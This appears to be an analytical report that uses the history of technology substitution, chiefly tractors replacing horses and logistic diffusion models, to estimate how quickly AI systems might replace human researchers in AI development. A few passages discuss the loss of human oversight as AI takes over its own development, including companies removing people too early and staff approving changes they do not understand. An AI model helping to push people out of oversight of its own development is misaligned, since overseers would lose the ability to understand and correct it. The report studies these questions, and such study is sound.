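# What past technology substitutions suggest about how fast AI will replace human AI researchers

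## The question, and the stages between a cheaper machine and the departure of people

Technology substitution happens when a new machine, material or method takes over work that something else used to do. Economic historians have closely studied a few cases: tractors replaced horses on American farms, steam engines replaced water wheels in factories, and automatic switches replaced the operators who connected telephone calls by hand. In each case, the old way of doing the job continued for years or decades after the new technology became cheaper. AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. People who work on AI have recently turned to the historical cases to forecast how long human researchers and engineers will stay if the models become good enough and cheap enough to do that work alone.

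Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did much to popularize the comparison recently. In December 2025 he published *Horses*, the text of a short talk. He pointed out that engines improved steadily for some two hundred years, and for most of that time the improvement made no difference to horses. Then, within about two decades, most of the horses in the United States were gone. Jones described a similar change in his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, about 80% of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming, and Claude was answering some 30,000 a month. He hoped people would get two decades, as horses did, but expected much less. After three hours, the post had 195 votes and 119 comments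 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, according to frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum.

Six months is very fast, but almost nothing about this work slowed the change down. A new employee only had to type the question into a different window, and could usually check the answer by trying it. Most of Claude's 30,000 answers cannot have displaced human ones, since people had only ever supplied 4,000. Jones kept his job, and said that answering questions was only part of it.

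There is also some evidence that AI does not generally improve suddenly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, distinguished "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly becomes good at a small set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves gradually at many tasks together. They drew more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in those jobs, and found little sign of crashing waves. This is consistent with Jones, because AI can take over a single task in half a year while its average performance over thousands of tasks improves smoothly. But the finding makes it risky to generalize from one task to a whole occupation, such as AI research, that involves many different tasks.

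### The development loop

An AI laboratory improves its models in a repeating cycle. Staff choose a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. They write code to test the idea and run the experiment on specialised chips, which are scarce enough that projects compete for them. One person then interprets the results, and another checks the work. The company's leaders decide which of the surviving ideas go into the next big training run, and whether to release the resulting model. The new model then becomes a tool for the next cycle, often before the public can use it (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Builds AI*, the source of this finding, reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

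Research scientists and research engineers do most of this work. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and divide up the computing power. Engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments from crashing, assemble datasets and look for ways to make everything run faster. In practice the two roles overlap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into four stages (ideas, design, running, analysis), and the research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty separate tasks, scoring each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In this report, *AI research labor* means all of this work, whether a person or an AI system does it, and *R&D compute* means the computing power used for experiments, excluding the final training run and serving customers.

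Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has an unusually detailed account of who does what. Together with the two studies above it gives roughly this division:

| Step | What people do | What AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decide which problems matter and when to give up on an approach | Propose hypotheses and experiments inside a problem that people have set |
| Write the code | Supply the goal, direct, correct | Write most of it |
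| Run the experiment | Divide the chips among projects, step in when large runs misbehave | Carry out well-specified experiments as well as skilled people, or better |
| Interpret the results | Judge which results to trust | Draw the charts, find patterns across runs, suggest a next step |
| Review | Read changes to the code, more slowly than the changes arrive | Read every proposed change for bugs and security flaws |
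| Decide what to train and release | Make the decision | Grade model outputs in the tests that inform it |

The boundary between the columns has been moving toward more senior work. Junior employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced employees are given a goal and work out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. By Anthropic's account, Claude has reached the middle level. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Claude is still weak at choosing goals. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024)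 expected roughly this order, because they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### Invention, crossover, half of all use, disappearance

The *incumbent input* is the worker, animal, machine or fuel that did a job before the new technology arrived. It was the horse on the farm, and it is the human researcher or engineer in the development loop. Four dates fall between the appearance of a rival and the end of the incumbent, and people who argue from history tend to treat them as one.

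Invention is when somebody first makes the new thing work. *Crossover* is when it does a given job, to the needed standard, at a lower full cost than the incumbent, and it can come much later. Robots are a current example. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with people on cost for 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. For nearly all of these tasks, employers have not yet had a cost reason to switch to robots, so the time since the first working robot does not show how fast substitution happens after crossover.

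The *adoption lag* is the delay between crossover and the point when a given user, or most users, switch. A convenient marker is the date when the new technology accounts for half of all use, partly because statistics on use often survive where nobody recorded the full cost of either option. The last date is the disappearance of the incumbent. Setting it requires a threshold, since some people still keep horses, and a decision about what to count. Jones's figures count living animals, not the share of farm work that animals did.

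The choice of dates greatly changes how fast a substitution appears to be. Jones starts with the steam engine, around 1700, and finds two centuries with no decline in horses, followed by a collapse. But no farmer could have ploughed with a steam engine of 1700. If we start instead from the first tractor that did a particular farmer's work for less than the farmer's horses did, most of the two centuries disappears and the collapse looks much less sudden.

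Crossover also comes at a different date for each job and each user. It seems to have come around the end of 2024 for answering new colleagues' questions at Anthropic, but there is decent evidence that it had not come for complete research projects by the autumn of 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The price of the AI's labor hardly matters when its results fall that far short, though these findings are early and compare the models with only one human technique.

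### Four degrees of departure

"AI replaces the researchers" can mean at least four things. Some of them could happen at a laboratory many years before the others, which might never happen at all.

In the mildest stage, AI does most of the tasks. People may still choose every task and correct the output as it arrives, but they would already look marginal if we only counted how many tasks they do.

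A stronger version is that AI leads most of the work. In *AI-led work*, an AI system directs most of the steps and people supply goals or corrections. Anthropic began publishing a figure for this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the scale resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at level 5 it runs with no human involvement. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026 and ran none of it fully autonomously.

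A later stage is the point at which no person is needed. To test how close a field is to it, the forecaster Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, imagines removing all the people and considers how much output would fall. In farming it would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce but still need someone to run them. Cotra calls the moment when machines first produce anything at all on their own *adequacy*. At *parity*, removing the people reduces output less than removing the machines would. At *supremacy*, removing the people raises output, as it does in computer chess, where a human partner only makes the play worse. She defines full automation in AI research as a point a little beyond parity, when the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. In April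 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked to be wrong.

The last stage is *human exit*, when people no longer do, direct or approve the steps of AI development. This could happen before or after people stop being needed. A company might keep people long after they stop adding to output, as a check on the models or because a government requires it. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may consider setting minimum levels of human involvement. A company might also remove people too early. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the effect on human control.

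People can also remain in the process without doing much. Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, so someone who approves changes without understanding them is still in the loop but isn't overseeing it. One employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The important effects may come before the last stage. The evaluation group METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report partly because its argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

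### What the old cases can inform

Tractors, steam engines and telephone switches are in the history books as substitutions because they all got past crossover. They are good evidence on how long users wait after crossover when the new machine is cheaper but worse at part of the job, when some users have much more to gain than others, when the old equipment still has years of life in it, when the work needs rearranging, or when the workers accept lower pay or move to other tasks. They cannot show whether crossover will come for the parts of AI research that people still do, because a sample of successful replacements leaves out the technologies that stayed too expensive or never became good enough.

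Experts disagree on that point, and more data will not easily settle it. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very high degrees of automation, and the other expected a slower climb and an early plateau. Each group could explain the other's best evidence in its own terms. If a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, those who expect rapid progress blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. The sceptics respond to a growing list of automated tasks by saying that those tasks were easy to describe and grade, so quick progress through them only means reaching the hard ones sooner. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but leaves both possibilities open. Judgment about which problems matter may be one more thing that models are bad at until they become good at it, or it may be something that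 more computing power and data cannot supply.

Cotra's farming example shows a further limit of the horse comparison. Tractors replaced horses, but farmers stayed to drive them. Machines have never yet run a major sector of the economy without people, so the old cases bear quite directly on how fast AI might take over particular tasks, but much less directly on a laboratory without people.

A tractor did little to improve the next tractor, but in the development loop, a model that takes over the coding helps to build its successor, which may then be good enough to take over some of the interpreting. Adoption at one step can therefore bring forward the crossover at another, so the delays may overlap, whereas on the farm they mostly came one after another.

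## How a falling price turns into a share of use

If crossover comes at a different date for each job and each user, use should shift gradually as the new technology gets cheaper. Economists measure the strength of this shift with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 3 and tractors become 1% cheaper relative to horses, farmers use about 3% more tractors per horse. The price has to be *quality-adjusted*, meaning divided by how much useful work the input does, so that a better machine at the same price counts as cheaper.

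### From price to share

Two finance economists at Louisiana State University, Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, derived adoption curves from a standard model of how buyers choose. If σ stays constant, then

new ÷ old = A × (price of new ÷ price of old)^(−σ)

The left side is the ratio of the two quantities in use. A is a constant that reflects how much users like the new technology for reasons other than price. The minus sign makes the ratio rise when the relative price falls.

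Now suppose that the relative price falls at a steady rate g. The ratio of new to old then grows at the rate σ × g. If t₀ is the date when people use equal amounts of both, the new technology's share of total use is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−σg(t − t₀)))

This is a *logistic* curve, the familiar S shape, which rises slowly at first, fastest at one half, and slowly again towards the end.

The *takeover time* is how long the new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of the combined use of the new and old technologies. Over that time, the ratio of new to old use grows 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. If the ratio grows at a rate of σg, this takes ln 81 ÷ (σg) years, or about 4.4 ÷ (σg).

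| σ | Fall in relative price between 10% and 90% | Takeover time at g = 5% a year | Takeover time at g = 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold | 88 years | 4.4 years |
| 3 | 4.3-fold | 29 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 9 years | 5 months |

The rates compound continuously, so 100% a year means that the price drops each year to 37% of what it was. That is a realistic speed for AI. Narayanan and Pace cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a rate of 104% a year. But the estimate only applies to things that models can already do, and the cost of a finished job falls more slowly than the cost of running the model if a person still has to set up the task and check the answer.

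In the middle row, the price has to fall 4.3-fold, whether that takes 29 years or 18 months. It may therefore be better to measure historical lags by how far the price fell than in years. If an old substitution took three decades, we should ask how far the relative price fell in that time, and then how long AI's relative price would take to fall as far.

This works only for the part of the delay that comes from price. The formula assumes that users adjust immediately to today's price, but retraining staff or waiting for a contract to run out takes just as long when prices are falling fast. If such waits add three years, the 29-year takeover becomes 32 years, only about 10% longer, but the 18-month takeover triples to four and a half years. So the faster the price falls, the larger the share of the total time that comes from delays the formula leaves out.

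### Price parity and the long tail

The new technology's share of use rises gradually as its price falls past the old technology's. If users like both equally at equal prices, each then has half of all use. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 3, a further 1% fall in the new technology's relative price raises its share from 50% to 50.75%. Everybody would switch at once only if the two were perfect substitutes, with σ infinite.

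Users often prefer what they know. Suppose they would split their use evenly only if the new technology cost half as much as the old. With σ at 3, the new technology would get 11% of use when the two cost the same, and 50% once its relative price had halved. That would take 14 years if the relative price fell at a continuous rate of 5% a year, or about eight months at 100%.

The market as a whole can follow this smooth curve even if each user switches all at once. We get exactly the same curve if users switch at different prices and the logarithms of those prices follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell curve. A high σ then means that users switch at similar prices. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018), a lecture by a University of Chicago economist, models farmers along these lines. Each farm pays a one-time cost to learn about a new seed, and large farms switch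 first because they gain more from it. The same slow adoption curve could therefore mean that the new technology is a poor substitute for everyone, or that it is an excellent substitute for some users and useless to others.

The incumbent's share also never reaches zero in this formula. With σ at 3 and the price falling by 5% a year, the new technology takes another 16 years to go from 90% to 99% of use, and 15 more to reach 99.9%. At 100% a year, each step takes about nine or ten months. A falling price can make people's share of AI research labor very small, but something else would have to bring it to zero, such as a company deciding that keeping the last few people in the process is no longer worth the trouble.

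### Share of use and share of spending

This report calls two inputs *complements* if σ is below 1, which means that more of one is worth little without more of the other. In that case, cheap AI would account for most of the use but hardly any of the spending.

Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on the new technology to spending on the old is proportional to the relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose σ is 0.5, a company starts by using and spending equal amounts on AI and on people, and AI's relative price then falls 100-fold. The company now uses ten times as much AI per unit of human work, but spends only a tenth as much on AI as on people. AI does 91% of the work, measured in the original units, and accounts for 9% of the spending. If σ were 3, the same fall in price would bring AI's share of both above 99.9%.

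Narayanan and Pace (2025) conclude in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets* that no price cut, however large, can give AI nearly all of the spending unless σ rises above 1. A count of tasks or lines of code could therefore show AI far ahead of the staff at a laboratory that still depends heavily on them and pays them most of its budget.

But σ can change over time. Contracts, established relationships and the effort of finding out about a new product can keep it low at first. Better models should also raise it, because they can replace people in more of the work. In their second paper, Narayanan and Pace let σ start near zero and rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. With the values they suggest as starting points, σ would take about 20 years to reach 1. I put almost no weight on that estimate, because one of the values is borrowed from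 the rate at which language models' prediction errors shrink, and the calculation leaves out better chips and growing investment.

### When the price falls because people use the thing

So far we have assumed that the price falls by a fixed percentage each year, a pattern that researchers in this field call Moore's law. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Narayanan and Pace find that under Wright's law the share follows a *log-logistic* curve, which is the same S-shaped curve with the logarithm of cumulative production in place of time.

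Suppose the price falls by 20% each time production to date doubles, and σ is 3. The new technology then goes from 10% to 90% of use over about 6.6 doublings. That takes about 6.6 years if production to date doubles every year, and about 33 years if it doubles every five years.

When cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, the two laws give the same curve. They differ once that growth slows, as it tends to when a market fills up. The price then falls more slowly, and the last users take longer to switch than the first did. For AI, Narayanan and Pace use compute instead of production, because models' errors shrink as a power law in the compute that goes into them. They cite a 2024 estimate that developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year. As long as growth like that continues, the curve over time should look logistic. If it slows, the upper part will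 stretch out.

### What the collected cases show

Researchers had found S-curves in records of use long before anyone derived them this way. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, assumed that the percentage growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share the old one still holds. This gives a logistic curve, so the ratio of new to old should follow a straight line when plotted over time on a logarithmic scale. In the 17 substitutions they tested, most points fell close to that line. The main outliers came from synthetic rubber, which got a large push during the Second World War.

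*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reprinted the 17 takeover times. The median is 26 years. The longest is 58 years, for synthetic rubber and synthetic fibers, and the shortest is a little over eight, for detergent replacing soap in Japan. In steelmaking, open-hearth furnaces needed 42 years to take over from the Bessemer process, but the basic oxygen furnace then took over from the open hearth in 10.5 years.

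In the formula, these takeover times imply values of σg from about 8% to 53% a year. Fisher and Pry's model contains no prices, so it cannot separate σ from g. Detergent may have replaced soap quickly because its price fell fast, or because people found it an easy substitute. The curves also describe only shares. Total production was much less regular, and an incumbent can lose share for years while its output grows.

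*Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) took money into account directly, restating work Mansfield first published in 1961. He followed a dozen innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, and counted the large firms that had introduced each one. According to Stokey's summary, the time it took for half of the firms to introduce an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

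Mansfield attributed the differences to how quickly an innovation paid for itself, relative to the payback time firms usually required, and to how much of a firm's assets it tied up. In his equation for railroads, an innovation that pays for itself in two-thirds of the required time takes roughly 22 years to spread from 10% to 90% of firms, while one that does so in half the required time takes fewer than ten. The equation fits closely, with a correlation of 0.997, but this is not very surprising because it has six adjustable numbers for only twelve innovations.

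Companies also take time to expand their use of a technology after introducing it. Among 30 railroads that Mansfield picked at random, diesels took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% of a company's locomotives. Six railroads took three or four years, and three took 14 or more. For AI laboratories, this spread within companies is a more useful comparison than the date of first use, because they have all begun to use AI in their research but differ in how much they use it.

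In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic study of a single technology, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn in American states and smaller farming districts, and described each curve by its starting date, speed and final ceiling. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, showed that most of the gap came from the supply of seed, not from southern farmers being slow to adopt it. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so crossover came later there.

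Once farmers could buy good seed, they switched faster where they had more to gain. Hybrid seed yielded 15 to 20% more nearly everywhere, which added many more bushels on rich land than on poor land. But even in Iowa the change took years, because farmers doubted the new seed and almost none planted their whole crop with it the first time. The price formula does not fit this case well. The hybrids' advantage was large from the start and roughly constant in percentage terms, so a steady fall in price cannot explain why use kept rising. Farmers were learning whether the seed worked, and they could test it only once a year.

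In the widest comparison across countries, Comin and Hobijn (2010, summarized by Stokey) estimated when some fifteen technologies first arrived in each of 166 countries, and found shorter lags for the more recent ones. A later study of the same data found that each technology spreads at a similar speed across countries, but that countries differ in how late they start. Fisher and Pry's detergents fit this pattern, with takeover times of 8.75 years in the United States and 8.25 in Japan, though Japan reached the halfway point 11 years later. The shorter lags for newer technologies are only weak evidence that AI will be adopted quickly, because they measure when a technology first reaches a country rather than when it replaces something there, and because recent inventions that are spreading slowly are less likely to be in such a dataset yet.

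### How far to trust the curves

A good logistic fit is weak evidence about what drives a substitution. The curve appears if prices fall steadily, but also if users copy one another, so that use spreads like an infection. Peterka derived it a third way, from the profits that competing industries reinvest. Fisher and Pry's model even seemed to work for steelmaking in the Soviet Union, where planners rather than markets allocated investment. A logistic fit to AI use therefore wouldn't show that falling costs caused the growth, or that cheaper models will keep use growing along the curve.

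The method has a mixed record at prediction. Cesare Marchetti, whose work on energy prompted Peterka's study, used American data from before 1940 to calculate oil's share of the country's energy up to 1970. He came within about one percent, but he did this afterwards, when oil was already known to have succeeded. Fisher and Pry's list contains one real forecast, that plastic would reach half of its market against metal in cars by 1981. Their takeover time of 16 years implied 90% by about 1989, but cars are still mostly metal.

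The other 16 cases had generally gone far enough by 1971 to look like successes. Failures are missing from this collection, as they are from the histories of tractors and telephone switches, and that is the most serious problem with using such collections to forecast. The median of 26 years estimates how long a takeover takes if one happens, but not how likely one is.

Griliches's corn data have less of this problem, because they include places where the new seed did badly. By 1959, hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, they had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because they were profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Someone who had studied only Iowa would have concluded that hybrid seed always replaces other seed completely.

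The ceiling is hard to estimate in advance, even for a technology that clearly succeeds. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) repeated Griliches's analysis with later data and better methods. By then, adoption in many states had passed the ceilings he had estimated. A lopsided curve with a longer upper tail also fitted 21 of the 31 states better than the logistic did. Griliches replied that he would now let the ceiling vary with economic conditions.

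It is especially hard to tell from early data where a curve will end. Suppose a technology has 1% of all use in its first year and 2% in its second. A logistic curve that ends at 100% gives 4.0% for the third year, and one that ends at 30% gives 3.9%. No ordinary survey could detect that difference, though by the sixth year the two curves have reached 25% and 17%. A forecaster who has only the first few points, as in most series on AI use inside laboratories, cannot estimate the ceiling from them and usually assumes it is 100%.

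Price data can also mislead if they cover only the machine. The price of American tractors fell sharply relative to the work they could do long before most farmers bought one, and Stokey attributes much of the later rapid adoption to rising farm wages.

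## Tractors and horses: when the crossover really came

Manufacturers began selling gasoline tractors to American farmers in 1902, but in 1940 more than 70% of farms still had horses or mules. Some economists have argued that tractors were cheaper for most of that time, which would mean farmers were remarkably slow to switch. Others have argued that tractors became cheaper only towards the end, so most of the delay came before this crossover and farmers switched fairly promptly after it. The adoption lag we should infer from this case depends greatly on which view is right.

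### How fast the horses went

The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated the number of tractors, horses and mules on farms for each year from 1910 to 1952. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) gives figures for 1960. A simple count understates the role of tractors, because by 1952 each one had displaced about 3.5 work animals. The share of farms' pulling power that came from tractors is therefore a more useful measure, and *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) provides it.

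| Year | Tractors | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,000 | 24.2 million | near zero |
| 1920 | 246,000 | 25.7 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 920,000 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 1.5 million | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 3.6 million | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 4.7 million | 3.0 million | 97% |

Jones said in a talk that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The loss on farms was 59%. Even measured from the 1918 peak of 26.7 million, the number on farms had fallen only 71% by 1950, and the fall did not reach 89% until 1960. Including city horses does not bring the 1930–1950 loss up to 90%, because most of them had gone before 1930. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell 89% in 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, as cars and trucks spread. Jones's speed is therefore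 about right for city horses, but not for the far more numerous horses on farms.

The number of horses and mules on farms fell faster over time. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, calculated declines of 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958, or roughly 3%, 6% and 10% a year. By the end, many of the remaining animals did very little work. In a 1956 survey, about a third of farms had worked a horse or mule that year, and two-thirds of those had done so on fewer than ten days.

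The date tractors reached half of all use depends heavily on the measure. Tractors first outnumbered animals in the 1954 census, with 4.69 million against about 4.1 million, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). But tractors already supplied more than half of the pulling power by about 1934. Their share of pulling power rose from 10% to 90% between roughly 1920 and 1952, a takeover time of about 32 years, which is a little longer than the median of 26 in Fisher and Pry's list.

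### Better tractors and more expensive labor

After adjusting for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1940s as in the 1920s, yet farmers bought tractors more slowly in the 1920s. Several economic historians concluded that something had held them back, such as a shortage of credit. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another didn't but should have.

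Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether farmers could have been behaving sensibly all along. Their model has none of the usual obstacles. A representative farmer rents everything, so nobody has to save up for a tractor or fears getting stuck with one, and nobody needs time to learn how to use it. Each year, the farmer picks the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land at current prices. Tractors and their drivers produce tractor work, horses and their handlers produce horse work, and the two combine into power:

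power = [a × (tractor work)^(−ρ) + (1 − a) × (horse work)^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on tractor work, and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is σ = 1 ÷ (1 + ρ). Manuelli and Seshadri estimated ρ at −0.82 from historical prices and quantities, which makes σ about 5.5. Tractor work was therefore a very good but imperfect substitute for horse work.

With σ that high, small changes in cost have large effects. Under the logistic formula, a takeover time of 32 years requires the relative cost of tractor work to fall by only about 2.5% a year, or 2.2-fold in total. This calculation is rough because pulling power is not quite what Manuelli and Seshadri measured, but it suggests the takeover could have been slow simply because relative costs changed slowly.

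To measure those costs, they collected prices, sales and technical features for almost every American tractor model made between 1919 and 1955. They estimated what buyers paid for each feature, and used those estimates to separate changes in quality from changes in price. The quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about a third. In an earlier estimate, the quality-adjusted price fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then hardly at all. Cheaper tractors therefore cannot explain why adoption accelerated after 1940.

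Wages fit the timing better. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horse farming used more labor than tractor farming, so its costs rose more when wages rose. Farmers could also substitute tractors for labor more easily than horses for labor. Manuelli and Seshadri put the elasticity of substitution at 1.7 for tractors and only 1.1 for horses.

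Their model reproduces the S-shaped growth in the number of tractors closely, without any delay in farmers' decisions. They then changed one input at a time:

| Change to the model | Effect on predicted tractor use |
|---|---|
| Wages stay at their 1910 level | About 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s |
| Tractor quality stays at its 1910 level | Far too few tractors in every decade, especially after 1940 |
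| Horse prices stay at their 1910 level | Almost no difference |
| Every elasticity in the power equations equals 1 | Far too few tractors |

Manuelli and Seshadri present rising wages as the more important cause, but these experiments seem to be stronger evidence for tractor quality. Without the rise in wages, farmers in the model still end up with about 70% as many tractors as they do with it.

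I think the study shows that the takeover could have been slow without obstacles, but it doesn't show that there were none. Manuelli and Seshadri chose parameters to match the stocks of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, and they estimated σ from the same history the model reproduces. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge partly makes up for leaving out adjustment costs. The model does worse on horses, showing a faster decline after 1940 than actually occurred. Real farmers could keep a horse for years after it stopped making sense to raise a new one.

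Rapid improvement can lead buyers to wait. In the model, the yearly cost of a tractor includes the value it loses when better ones come out, so expecting rapid progress makes today's tractor more expensive to own. AI researchers have less reason to wait, because they can usually switch to a new AI model as soon as it comes out.

### Farm size, horse prices and breeding

Much of the older research estimated the farm size at which a tractor paid for itself, then counted the farms above it. Olmstead and Rhode objected that farmers could change the size of their farms. In a 1916 study of Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44% had. Owners of smaller farms could also plow for their neighbors for a fee. Between 1915 and 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some work of this kind.

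Olmstead and Rhode used state-level data from 1920 to 1959 to estimate how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other. A 10% increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8%, and a 10% increase in those odds raised cropland per farm by a little over 2%. A break-even farm size calculated from 1920 farms would therefore miss farms that grew because their owners had bought, or were planning to buy, a tractor.

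Larger farms explain only about 8% of the total rise in the log odds of owning a tractor. Cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, explain another 22%. Most of the rest comes from nationwide changes over time that Olmstead and Rhode could not measure separately, including better tractors and the spread of information about them. Improvements in quality may have played a large role, but farmers may also have been slow to learn about tractors.

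Cost comparisons from the period tend to find little difference between tractors and horses. Olmstead and Rhode explain that tractors were making horses cheaper, so similar costs did not mean the crossover was still some way off. The real price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Tractors also lowered the price of feed by reducing the number of animals that ate it and helping farmers grow more. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, yet the price of horses had halved in five years. To reduce the local supply, some Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they had taken as trade-ins to the South.

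This may conflict less than it seems to with Manuelli and Seshadri's finding that horse prices hardly mattered. They changed only the purchase price of the animal, a small part of the cost of farming with horses. Olmstead and Rhode's argument also depends on feed, the largest expense of keeping horses.

The low price of existing horses could keep them at work, but it also gave breeders little reason to raise more. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a mature horse by the cost of rearing one. They called this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which economists use to judge whether new equipment is worth building. When the ratio fell by 10% and stayed there, the number of colts per horse fell by about 7 to 9%.

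Breeders reacted long before most farmers had a tractor. Colts under a year old fell from 9% of farm horses and mules in 1914 to 3.4% in 1925, according to USDA's series. The number of licensed stallions in the main breeding states typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. By 1931, government officials were warning that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population. The average age of the remaining horses rose from about nine in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

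By the mid-1920s, horses accounted for only 15 to 30% of the new power that farmers were adding each year, but in 1930 they still supplied 60% of the pulling power on farms. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because Olmstead and Rhode rated tractors more generously when calculating new power. But the gap is large enough to show that most new investment had switched to tractors years before most of the pulling power in use had.

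I would not use the collapse in horse breeding to date the tractor's crossover, because breeders were also losing their city market, most of which cars and trucks had eliminated by 1925. Breeders also had to look ahead, since a colt took about three years to mature and then worked for many more. So their decisions in 1920 depended on what they expected horses to be worth in the 1930s, as well as what a horse cost to use that year.

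The trend reversed for a while. Colts rose from 2.6% of farm horses and mules in 1932 to 5.3% in 1938. Wages had halved in the early years of the Depression and the real price of tractors had risen, so raising horses became somewhat more attractive again. A crossover can be undone if the new technology becomes more expensive or the labor it saves becomes cheaper.

### Wheat first, corn later

The same tractor was useful on some farms and nearly useless for much of the work on others, which a single national measure of tractor quality doesn't show. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross (2016) looked at this difference across more than a thousand Midwestern counties.

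Ford's Fordson, which came out in 1917, was the first commercially successful small tractor. It could plough and help to harvest wheat, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn without destroying the crop. Corn needs repeated weeding between the rows, so corn farmers still had to keep horses. Gross argues that early tractors could not replace animal power on these farms "at any price".

Tractors that could only plough could still replace some horses. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that ploughing took so much power that farmers often kept one or two more horses than they needed for the rest of the year. A tractor that only ploughed was worth buying if it cost less than those extra horses. One that did all the fieldwork could save the much larger cost of all the horses used for that work.

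International Harvester's Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925, was the first successful general-purpose tractor. It had high ground clearance and adjustable wheels, so it could weed between rows as well as plough. Executives had voted to stop funding the project in 1921, but the company's president saved it. Other manufacturers copied the design. According to Olmstead and Rhode, general-purpose tractors rose from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Gross's count from serial numbers, which covers four large manufacturers, puts the change several years earlier.

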